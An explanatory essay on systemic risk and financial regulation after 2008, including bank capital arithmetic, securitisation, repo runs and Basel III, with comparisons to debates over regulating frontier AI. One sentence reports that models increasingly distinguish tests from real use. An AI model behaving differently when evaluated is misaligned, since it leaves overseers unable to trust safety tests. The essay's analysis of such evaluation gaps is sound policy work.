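# Financial regulation after 2008 and what it suggests for governing hidden AI risk

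## What is systemic risk, and what does it mean to regulate after a failure?

Financial regulation consists of the rules, inspections and emergency powers governments use to try to keep banks, insurers and markets from failing in ways that hurt people who had no part in the failure. Governments rewrote much of it after the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when losses on American mortgages caused some of the world's largest financial firms to collapse or come close to it. Supervisors had been watching many of those firms for years, but mostly one at a time, and much of the danger lay in what the firms owed each other and in the assets they had in common.

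People now raise a similar worry about artificial intelligence. A few companies train the most capable general-purpose models, many businesses build on them, and nobody has a full view of what could go wrong across the whole system. Whether finance offers any lessons for AI depends on how banks fail, which takes a little arithmetic to explain.

### A bank with $3 of capital

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, with $10 in cash and $90 in loans to households and firms. It borrowed $97 of that money, mostly from depositors. The other $3 belongs to its owners. This is the bank's capital, and it absorbs losses before anyone else's money does. Leverage is the ratio of assets to capital, here 100 divided by 3, or about 33. The inverse of that ratio, 3%, is the loss on assets that would wipe out the bank's capital. If $3 of loans go bad, the assets are worth $97, the debts are still $97 and the owners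 have nothing. If the same bank had started with $10 of capital, it would have $7 of capital left after that loss.

Capital refers to where a bank's funds came from, though people often picture it as money in a vault. The money in the vault affects liquidity, which is the bank's ability to pay its debts on the day they fall due. A bank can have enough capital and still run out of cash.

Depositors can withdraw their money on any day, while the bank's loans come due over years. Suppose depositors ask for $22 in one week. The bank pays out its $10 of cash and has to raise the other $12 by selling loans quickly, to buyers who will pay only 80 cents on the dollar. It must sell $15 of loans to get $12, and the $3 loss wipes out its capital, although every borrower was still paying. A depositor who sees this coming does best to withdraw first, even if they think the loans are good, so a rumour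 can start a run. Governments reduce this incentive with deposit insurance and with a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends in a panic when no one else will.

Losses can spread from one bank to others through asset sales. If the original bank loses $1, it has $99 of assets and $2 of capital, so its leverage rises from 33 to almost 50. To get back to 33, it can raise new capital, which is scarce in bad times, or it can sell roughly $32 of assets and use the money to repay debt, leaving about $67 of assets. If only one bank does this, the market will probably absorb the sales. If all banks hold similar loans and sell in the same month, prices fall and every bank takes a further loss.

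### Systemic risk and the crisis

That spiral is one form of systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads until a whole system stops working and harms people outside it. The regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's watchdog for the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could bring "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". Because the disruption must threaten the real economy, a hundred hedge funds could lose everything without meeting the definition, provided the losses stopped with their investors. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares this definition with older academic ones, which stress either the breakdown of an entire system rather than its parts, or losses that spread along a chain of institutions.

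Writers on AI use "systemic risk" differently from writers on finance. The EU's AI Act applies the term to the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is a measure of one model's size. Hacker and colleagues object that research on finance has for decades looked at how the components of a system interact, and the objection seems right for any comparison with 2008.

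The crisis lasted about two years. American house prices peaked in 2006, and by early 2007 lenders that specialised in subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit, were going bankrupt. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value the mortgage securities in them, and banks grew wary of lending to each other. In September savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, in the first run on a British bank in more than a century. In March 2008 lenders stopped lending to Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In September 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on the 15th. A day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend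 the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. The same day, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its one-dollar shares were worth less than a dollar, which set off a run on funds that savers had treated as cash. In October Congress approved a $700 billion rescue, and the Treasury used part of it to put new capital into banks. The American recession ended in June 2009, but unemployment kept rising, to 10% that October.

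So much risk went unseen before 2008 partly because of how supervisors understood their job. Regulation was mostly microprudential, meaning that its rules aimed to keep each firm sound. According to Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, this approach assumed that shocks reach banks from outside the financial system, as a recession or a pandemic does, and that a supervisor can study one bank's prospects while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. If both assumptions were true, the system would be sound as long as each bank was.

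The crisis contradicted both assumptions. The shock came largely from within finance, through subprime lending and the securities that firms had built on it. When banks sold assets and cut lending to protect their capital ratios, they pushed down asset prices for other banks and deprived the economy of credit. Kress and Zhang cite a finding that new loans to large borrowers fell by 79% between mid-2007 and late 2008. They call the error a fallacy of composition, because conduct that was prudent for each bank made the whole system more fragile.

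Macroprudential regulation tries to correct this with rules and monitoring meant to keep the whole system sound, including against risks that no single firm can see. It covers both the risk that builds up over a boom and the debts and shared holdings that tie firms together at a given moment. A common analogy compares it to public health, which protects populations, and firm-by-firm regulation to medicine, which treats patients. The "myth" in Kress and Zhang's title is the belief that the post-crisis rules made regulation macroprudential. They argue that most of those rules are enlarged versions of the old firm-by-firm ones.

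### Acting without a failure to point to

The main American reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, after a deep recession. Its drafters had a failure on record, with dates and balance sheets, and voters who wanted something done. Regulators seldom have either. Regulating after a failure means acting with more knowledge and political will, but only after the harm is done. It also risks producing rules that fit the last failure better than the next.

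No AI failure on that scale has happened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, calls the resulting difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious damage.

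The 2008 crisis illustrates the danger of regulating too late, and the use of training computation to decide which AI models need stricter treatment illustrates the danger of regulating too early. Developers have since made models more capable by using more computation after training, when the model answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine thresholds based on training computation. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is already under scrutiny for revision, according to Hacker and colleagues.

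Evidence is delayed partly because developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. The technology also contributes to the delay. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. These problems are greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

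People also disagree about what should count as evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a loose group, including the investor Martin Casado, that would avoid highly committal policy until the evidence is compelling. The paper argues that delaying transparency and accountability rules for this reason is counterproductive. That argument is hard to fault for such rules, since they would supply much of the missing evidence, but it gives weaker support for costly restrictions on what companies may build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a broader definition of evidence, which includes simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as well as harms that people have already suffered.

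### Precaution, triggers and repair

Precaution means acting on a danger before it is proven, because the damage could be too great or too permanent to wait. Advocates of early binding rules for AI take this approach. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses international law to apply the precautionary principle to the possibility that AI threatens human existence, and its subtitle includes the phrase "obligation to regulate". The case for such an obligation depends largely on whether the principle requires states to act or only justifies action, and on how far states may weigh the costs.

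Critics say that precaution fails this weighing because it gives up the gains from a new technology to avoid harms that may never come. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself favour acting early where harm would spread swiftly and exponentially, as in a pandemic. The bank that loses $1 and sells $32 of assets shows why this condition matters. The case for precaution with AI depends heavily on whether AI failures would spread like that, which is a separate question.

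Evidence-triggered regulation imposes binding rules only after specified evidence of harm or danger appears. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea most fully for AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has dangerous capability X must delay its release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Companies could adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could later enforce the ones that worked.

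In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Once a model reaches that point, its developer may offer it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must secure it well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. The appeal is political as much as technical, because people who think the capability is close can expect protection soon, while people who think it is remote commit to little more than some testing.

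Much depends on the testing, though. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help someone do, specified harmful things. The ideal test here would give novices the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group, but nobody can run it. Evaluators can instead use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions much easier than the real task, as most did in 2024. A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well shows rather little, and more models do well as they improve.

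Anthropic, one of the leading developers, ran into this problem. In May 2025 it switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, Karnofsky, by then at the company, wrote that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". He described a potentially vast "grey zone" between failing to show safety and showing danger. The same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did so because pausing alone would let less careful rivals pull ahead, and because the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare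 that a model had crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky concedes in a 2024 essay that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents. This limit matters more for a comparison with finance, because mortgage risk before 2007 built up one loan at a time.

The remaining stance is to repair harm after it happens. In its pure form, courts award damages and legislatures write rules once something has gone wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to this stance in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, though they defend resilience, which they say combines action before and after the event. They distrust attempts to estimate AI risk in advance. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from a precise model of the game, but AI catastrophe has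 no such record or model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They would therefore focus on limiting the damage from whatever happens, through early warning systems, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for likely targets.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that precautionary limits on AI companies need a stronger justification than other rules, because they restrict people based on anticipated harm and burden toolmakers for what malicious users might do. It estimates that such limits would delay freely downloadable models from catching up by only a few months. The essay concedes that governments have so far invested poorly in resilience. It also concedes that the early internet, its preferred precedent, went through a period when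 teenagers could bring down major websites, and that government action might have prevented some of that harm.

Bank capital is a resilience measure in this sense. The $3 in the example covers losses from a bad loan, a fraud or a pandemic equally well, so nobody has to forecast which will happen. But someone has to decide before the loss that $3 is too little, and make banks hold more when they would rather not. This kind of resilience needs a binding rule in place before losses occur, so Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to the precautionary one in practice than the debate suggests.

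Existing AI law is mostly reactive. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that are home to no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

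## How did so much risk build up unseen before 2008?

Supervisors who wait for harm before acting can still limit the damage if they notice trouble growing. Before 2008 most of them did not notice, although American mortgage lending was large and visible. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) puts new subprime loans at about $600 billion in 2006, up from $97 billion ten years earlier. Few people could say who would bear the losses if those loans were not repaid, because several layers of finance separated borrowers from the investors who ended up with the risk.

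### Making AAA securities from risky loans

Lenders sold most subprime mortgages for securitisation, in which loans are pooled and claims on the pool are sold in layers, called tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. For example, a bank might pool two loans, each with a 90% chance of repaying $1 and a 10% chance of repaying nothing, and sell two claims that each promise $1. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either loan defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, both loans default 1% of the time (10% of 10%), and the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky loans. If the loans always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than either loan.

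Real loans fall somewhere in between. If p is the chance that one loan defaults and ρ is the correlation between the two defaults, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the senior claim's risk from 1% to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. Mistakes about p matter too, since doubling it to 20% quadruples the senior claim's risk to 4% even when the loans are independent. Anyone grading the senior claim has to know how often loans default together in bad times, and large-scale subprime lending was too new to have been through any.

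Rating agencies, firms that score debt by its chance of default, did the grading, with AAA as the top score. They had built their business on judging one company's bonds at a time, so they could ignore correlation. To see how demanding the new task was, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years and a rating just below investment grade. In each pool, the senior tranche, the 88% that took losses only after the first 12%, earned an AAA rating. The economists then combined the 40 middle tranches, which took losses between 6% and 12%, into a new pool and sliced it the same way. Everything above the new pool's bottom 6% also earned an AAA rating.

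Raising the assumed chance of default from 5% to 10% cut the expected payoff of the original senior tranches by about 0.01%, but it cut the expected payoff of the AAA-rated middle tranche of the re-pooled securities by half.

Re-pooling was common by then. These products are generally called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the share of CDOs built from other securitised assets rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and rating agencies later cut 27 of them from AAA to junk.

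Pooling loans also changed when losses would occur. A large pool averages out individual misfortunes, such as a borrower's illness, so its senior tranches lose money mainly in a general slump, when their owners are also losing money on their other investments. Ratings didn't capture this because they measure how likely a loss is, not when it would occur.

Rating agencies had a reason to be generous, since the issuer of a security pays for its rating. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from structured products. But *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left issuers less room to shop for a lenient one. The paper attributes the generous ratings more to statistical models that ignored how defaults rise together across an economy. In March 2007, analysts at Fitch told an investment firm that their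 model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period.

### Guarantees that brought the risk back

Securitisation was supposed to spread mortgage risk among many investors, but banks took much of that risk back through conduits, separate companies they set up to buy securities. A conduit paid for the securities by issuing asset-backed commercial paper, IOUs due within weeks or months, and the bank promised to repay the holders if the conduit could not. The assets stayed off the bank's balance sheet. A bank needed about $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary loans on its own books. Before 2004, an American bank needed no capital for a short-term guarantee on the same loans in a conduit, and from 2004 it needed 80 cents.

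In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) report that commercial banks put $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits with guarantees of this kind, and conclude that saving capital was an important motive. When buyers stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper in August 2007, the losses fell almost entirely on the banks rather than on outside investors. Acharya and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the study that banks had used the conduits to concentrate risk rather than disperse it.

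The insurer AIG also concentrated risk by selling credit default swaps, in which the seller collects a regular fee and pays out if a particular security defaults. By 2007 it had sold protection on about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities, mostly senior tranches of CDOs. The law did not treat the swaps as insurance, so AIG did not have to hold an insurer's reserves against them. Banks that bought protection could regard their CDOs as safe, but they now depended on AIG's ability to pay and had little idea how much protection it had sold to others.

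Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the securities fell in price or if rating agencies cut AIG's own rating, even if no security had defaulted. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, found that AIG's senior managers did not know about these terms. The agencies cut AIG's rating on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, and AIG's customers demanded cash that the company did not have.

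### Borrowing overnight

Investment banks, which had no insured deposits, relied heavily on a form of short-term borrowing called repo. In a repo, a firm sells securities and promises to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The lender keeps the securities if the firm fails. A lender who advances $95 against a $100 bond applies a "haircut" of 5%. According to the Commission, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its owners' money and $383.6 billion of liabilities at the end of 2007, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Its leverage was about 33, the same as the bank with $3 of capital.

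Repo lenders can run on a firm without asking for their money back, by raising the haircut, which is the share of the collateral's value they won't lend against. A firm that holds $100 of bonds and faces no haircut can borrow the full $100 against them. If lenders then raise the haircut to 20%, the firm has to find $20 by the next day. It will probably sell bonds, which lowers their price and gives lenders a reason to raise haircuts again.

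*Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2009) argues that a run on repo turned a mortgage problem into a general panic. Using records from a large dealer bank, it averages the haircuts on nine kinds of collateral, excluding US government bonds. The average rose from zero in the first half of 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Haircuts varied widely by type of collateral. During 2008 the mean was under 1% on corporate bonds, 9.5% on highly rated securities backed by car, credit card and student loans, and 68% on a group that included all subprime securities.

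The average gives each kind of collateral equal weight, regardless of how much firms borrowed against it, and counts a market that has shut as a haircut of 100%. It therefore measures the terms of borrowing, not the amounts. In *Sizing Up Repo*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) looked at the amounts, using the records of money market funds and securities lenders, two of the main sources of repo cash. Short-term funding for private asset-backed securities shrank by $1.4 trillion between mid-2007 and mid-2009. Repo accounted for only $182 billion of that, while commercial paper issued by conduits accounted for $662 billion. *Sizing Up Repo* concludes that the run on repo was not central to the overall collapse, though it hit a few large dealers hard, including Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

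Their data cover lending through a clearing bank. They had none on bilateral repo, which dealers and hedge funds arrange directly, and as far as they knew regulators had none either. *Who Ran on Repo?* (Gorton, Metrick and Ross, 2020) used data on borrowers instead. Repo funding for American banks and dealers fell by $914 billion between mid-2007 and early 2009. In the Federal Reserve's accounts, reported borrowing before the crisis exceeded reported lending by $632 billion. This gap, entered as a "statistical discrepancy", was larger than the entry for any lender. By early 2009 it had shrunk to $63 billion. The discrepancy can include errors as well as unreported lending, so the size of the bilateral run is still uncertain. The commercial paper run came first and is better documented, but more than a decade after the crisis economists were still trying to work out who had been lending to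 Wall Street.

### Calm markets and divided supervisors

Years of quiet markets had made all of this look safe. Banks measured trading risk largely by "value at risk", the loss a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. They estimated it from recent price movements. Suppose a trading desk is at its $10 million limit and prices become half as volatile. The desk can double its holdings without breaching the limit. If volatility returns to its old level, the measure rises to $20 million, and every desk that followed the same rule has to sell at the same time.

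The prices that Gorton and Metrick collected show that as late as the first half of 2007, traders expected trouble for subprime securities but almost none for the firms that owned them. Between January and June, the extra yield on an index of riskier subprime securities rose from about 1.5 percentage points to 6.7. Over the same period, banks charged each other only about 0.08 percentage points extra for the risk of a three-month loan. Insuring the debt of Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender that failed in 2008, cost about 0.35% a year.

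Each American supervisor watched part of the financial system. The Federal Reserve oversaw bank holding companies, and state officials oversaw insurers and many of the nonbank mortgage lenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw the big investment banks under a voluntary programme. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, supervised the whole AIG group because AIG owned one. Firms could also change supervisor by changing their legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, and the Inquiry Commission describes the result as a race to the weakest supervisor. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created.

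A single agency would not have been enough. Britain had put banks, insurers and securities firms under one regulator, and Northern Rock failed anyway. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, by Inquiry Commission members Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, distinguishes two kinds of failure, which helps explain why. In contagion, which it likens to flu, one firm's failure brings down others that have direct financial links to it. In a common shock, which it likens to food poisoning, unconnected firms fail together because they made the same bet. Supervisors with a complete record of who owed what to whom could have seen the routes for contagion, but not that hundreds of firms were betting on house prices. Someone had to add up housing exposure across the whole system to see that, and a number of firms could not easily add up even their own exposure across divisions.

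### Was the crisis avoidable?

The Inquiry Commission concluded in January 2011 that the crisis was avoidable. It said regulators had ample power and chose not to use it. The Federal Reserve alone could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending across the country. The SEC could have made the investment banks hold more capital, and the New York Fed and others could have restrained Citigroup. Only the six Democratic appointees endorsed the report.

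Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, all Republican appointees, replied that the majority had described bad events without explaining them. Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia also had housing bubbles, some of them with little American-style securitisation. Large financial firms failed in Germany, Iceland and Britain under different and sometimes stricter rules. A lack of will in America cannot explain all of this. The three traced the crisis to ten causes, starting with a flood of savings from China, other developing countries and oil exporters that made credit cheap in America and Europe.

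They also regard the slicing and re-pooling of mortgages as incidental, because rearranging payments leaves the total risk in a mortgage unchanged. They are right about the total, but the simulation by Coval and colleagues suggests that re-pooling moved risk into securities where a small error did great damage. The owners of those securities believed they held the safest debt available.

The international comparison is a strong argument against blaming American deregulation alone, but weaker evidence that the crisis was unavoidable. Hennessey and colleagues themselves say the comparison leads them to rank weak international capital and liquidity standards higher among the causes, and governments had written those standards. Some of the firms that failed had leverage of 35 or more, and more of them would have survived under stricter limits agreed across countries. Whether officials had good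 enough reason to impose such limits in 2005 depends on what they could have known.

### Concealed, uncollected or discounted

Calling risk "unseen" can mean three things. Concealed risk is known to someone who keeps it from others. Uncollected risk is visible, but the facts are scattered across records that nobody has put together. Discounted risk is known, but people give it too little weight.

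Lehman's "Repo 105" is the clearest case of concealment. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, described it in his 2010 report. Near the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash it borrowed. Because of the extra $5, it treated the deal as a sale under the accounting rules, even though it had agreed to take the securities back within days. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so it reported fewer assets for the same capital, and therefore lower leverage. After publishing its quarterly figures, it borrowed again to buy the securities back. In mid-2008 Lehman removed about $50 billion of assets this way, which lowered its reported net leverage from 13.9 to 12.1.

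That was less than a tenth of Lehman's assets. Its holdings of real estate and related securities contributed far more to its collapse. They had reached $111 billion by the end of 2007, more than four times its equity, and investors could read about them in its accounts.

Much more of the risk was visible, but nobody had collected the information about it. The study of conduits drew on reports that Moody's had been publishing all along, and each of AIG's customers had a copy of its own contract. Thousands of separate lenders and borrowers held the records of bilateral repo, and no agency had asked for them.

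The largest share of the risk was probably known but discounted. At the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole conference in 2003, Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned that low inflation could lull central banks while credit and asset prices climbed together to dangerous levels. Their colleagues were already testing statistical indicators based on that pattern. At the same conference in 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued that fund managers' pay rewarded them for taking risks that bring steady gains and, rarely, a catastrophic loss, and for taking the same risks as their competitors. He added that banks might be keeping more risk than they seemed to, and that lending between banks could freeze if people lost confidence in them. Lawrence Summers, a former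 Treasury secretary, told the audience that he found the premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided.

None of the three men gave a date or singled out subprime CDOs, and officials hear many warnings that turn out to be wrong. Still, Rajan had described the mechanism well, two years early, to the people best placed to look into it. In the summer of 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury secretary Henry Paulson were still assuring the public that the subprime trouble would be contained. The official stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had given no warning either.

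Some people inside the industry had doubts. In December 2006 a manager at a rating agency wrote to a colleague that he hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, said that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that his bank was "still dancing".

Mid-level managers in securitisation generally did not buy and sell their own homes as if they saw the crash coming, although remarks like these suggest that insiders did and took the money while they could. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, traced the home purchases of about 400 of these managers and compared them with those of stock analysts who did not follow housing companies and of lawyers outside finance. Managers who expected a crash should have sold in time, or at least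 put off buying a bigger house. On average they did neither. Some bought more aggressively during the boom, and as a group they did worse on their homes than the comparison groups.

The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that most of the industry knew about the risk, although people buy homes to live in as well as to invest, and chief executives may have known more than their middle managers. If a supervisor had asked these managers in 2006 how risky their securities were, most would probably have given an honest but wrong answer.

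## What rules and institutions did the crisis produce?

Most of the rules that followed the crisis aim to help banks survive losses nobody has predicted, because asking bankers better questions would not have been enough. Other reforms try to collect the facts that supervisors lacked before 2008 and to make somebody responsible for examining those facts as a whole.

The main international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from more than two dozen countries. Its members agree on minimum standards, but the Committee cannot make law, so each government writes its own version. The Committee's *Basel III* (2010) blamed the severity of the crisis on banks that had borrowed too much, let the amount and quality of their capital decline, and held too few assets they could quickly turn into cash.

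### More capital, of a better kind

The Basel rules measure capital against risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its judged riskiness:

Capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

When regulators proposed changes in March 2026, American rules gave ordinary mortgages a risk weight of 50% and most company loans 100%, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher. At those weights, a bank with $100 of mortgages and $100 of company loans has risk-weighted assets of $50 plus $100, or $150, so a requirement of 8% means $12 of capital.

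The requirement was already 8% before the crisis, but only 2% had to be common equity, meaning shareholders' money and retained profits. Much of the rest could consist of securities that counted as capital but behaved like debt. When losses came, they fell on common equity. The Committee tightened the definition of common equity. The BIS's *Strengthened capital framework*, which compares the old and new rules, equates the old 2% to about 1% under the new definition for an average international bank.

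The new minimum for common equity is 4.5%, or $6.75 for the example bank. At least 6% must be Tier 1 capital, which includes common equity and securities that have no repayment date and let the bank skip payments. Long-term debt that ranks behind deposits can make up the rest of the 8%.

On top of the minimum, banks need a "conservation buffer" of common equity worth 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Early in the crisis, many banks kept buying back shares and paying dividends and generous bonuses while their condition worsened. The Committee attributed much of this to a collective action problem, since any bank that cut its dividend risked looking weak.

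A bank whose common equity falls below 7% can still operate normally, but the further it falls, the more of its earnings it must keep. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the share at 40% just under 7%, rising in steps to 100% near the minimum. If the example bank had $8 of common equity, its ratio would be 5.3% and it could pay out only a fifth of its earnings. Its managers would no longer have to choose between keeping earnings and looking healthy. Investors might still take the restriction as bad news, though, which gives banks a reason to avoid using the buffer.

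National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% when credit is growing too fast. Global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, must also meet a surcharge of 1% to 3.5%, because their failure would do the most damage to others. A bank with a 2% surcharge therefore needs common equity of 9%. The Committee initially left the top bracket empty and said it would add a 4.5% bracket if any bank reached the top one, so that even the largest bank would face a higher surcharge if it kept growing.

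Several changes to the risk weights address specific mistakes from before 2008. Banks need more capital against re-pooled securities, like the CDOs that rating agencies had graded AAA, and against guarantees to off-balance-sheet conduits. They also had to add a measure of trading risk based on a year of severe market stress, so that a few calm years would no longer make their holdings look safe. Loans to other financial firms carry higher weights because those firms tend to get into trouble together.

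### Why there are two measures

Risk weights are still judgements, and the crisis showed how wrong they could be. Basel III therefore added a second test that ignores them:

Leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure, at least 3%

Total exposure covers loans and securities at roughly their accounting value, plus an allowance for derivatives and off-balance-sheet commitments. The example bank has $200 of exposure, so it needs $6 of Tier 1 capital. The weighted rule requires more, $12 of total capital, of which $9 must be Tier 1.

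Now suppose the bank replaces its loans with $200 of AAA-rated mortgage securities, many of which had a weight of 20% before the crisis. Its risk-weighted assets fall to $40, and the 8% requirement falls to $3.20. The bank could then hold assets worth more than 60 times its capital, and a 1.6% loss on them would wipe out that capital. The leverage ratio still requires $6. *Basel III leverage ratio framework* (2017), published by the FSI, the training arm of the Bank for International Settlements, notes that many banks built up excessive leverage before the crisis while their risk-based ratios looked strong.

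Of the two Tier 1 minimums, the leverage ratio is the stricter once a bank's average risk weight falls below 50%. The average can be that low because the assets are safe or because someone has misjudged their risk, and the leverage ratio does not distinguish between these cases.

For the same reason, the leverage ratio would work badly alone. If the example bank swapped its mortgages for more company loans, the weighted requirement would rise from $12 to $16, but the leverage requirement would stay at $6. A bank that had to meet only the leverage ratio could take more risk without raising more capital.

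The 3% minimum is also low. It lets a bank's exposures reach 33 times its capital, about the same leverage as Bear Stearns reported at the end of 2007, though Basel III defines capital more strictly and counts more exposures. G-SIBs must add half their capital surcharge to the 3%, and the largest American banks had to meet 5% until regulators lowered that requirement in a rule they completed in late 2025.

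Large banks can get permission to estimate some risks with their own models. In 2017 the Committee agreed on a floor that requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the amount given by the standard weights. In the Committee's illustration, a bank's risk-weighted assets are 76 under its own models and 140 under the standard weights. The bank must use 101.5 (72.5% of 140), which raises its 8% capital requirement from about 6.1 to 8.1.

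### Cash for a month and funding for a year

No international liquidity standard existed when Northern Rock and Bear Stearns ran short of cash, so the Committee wrote two. The first covers a sudden run:

Liquidity Coverage Ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress, at least 100%

High-quality liquid assets are mainly cash, central bank reserves and government bonds. The Basel Committee's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio* describes a scenario in which some depositors leave, lenders demand larger haircuts or refuse to renew loans, and customers draw on credit lines. The bank also suffers a rating cut of up to three notches, which triggers demands for collateral like those that overwhelmed AIG.

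The result depends on how much money the scenario assumes will leave. The bank with $3 of capital had $10 of cash. If the scenario assumes net outflows of $10, the bank passes with a ratio of 100%, but it still fails when depositors ask for $22 in a week.

Banks may dip below 100% in a crisis, since the assets are meant to be used, but they must tell their supervisors immediately. Kress and Zhang consider the rule mainly microprudential because it puts each bank's safety first, possibly harming the wider system. A bank defending its ratio may refuse to lend to others that need cash. In its guidance, the Committee tells supervisors to watch for this.

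The second standard limits the use of short-term borrowing to pay for long-term loans:

Net Stable Funding Ratio = available stable funding ÷ required stable funding, at least 100%

The Basel Committee's *Net stable funding ratio* weights each source of money by how likely it is to stay for a year. Capital and borrowing that lasts at least a year count in full, and the most stable household deposits count at 95%. Loans of less than six months from other financial firms do not count. The other side of the ratio requires more stable funding for assets that are hard to sell.

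Suppose a bank has $100 of company loans that are years from repayment, funded with $8 of capital, $50 of stable household deposits and $42 borrowed overnight from other financial firms. Its available stable funding is the $8 of capital plus 95% of the deposits, or $55.50. The loans require stable funding equal to 85% of their value, or $85, so the bank has only 65% of the stable funding it needs. To comply, it could replace $29.50 of its overnight borrowing with debt lasting more than a year, which would normally cost more. Before 2007, banks avoided that cost by borrowing short-term.

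### Letting a large firm fail

Basel III applies to banks, but Lehman and AIG were not banks. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for any nonbank that a new council designates as a threat to the financial system, and for bank holding companies with more than $50 billion of assets. Congress later raised that threshold.

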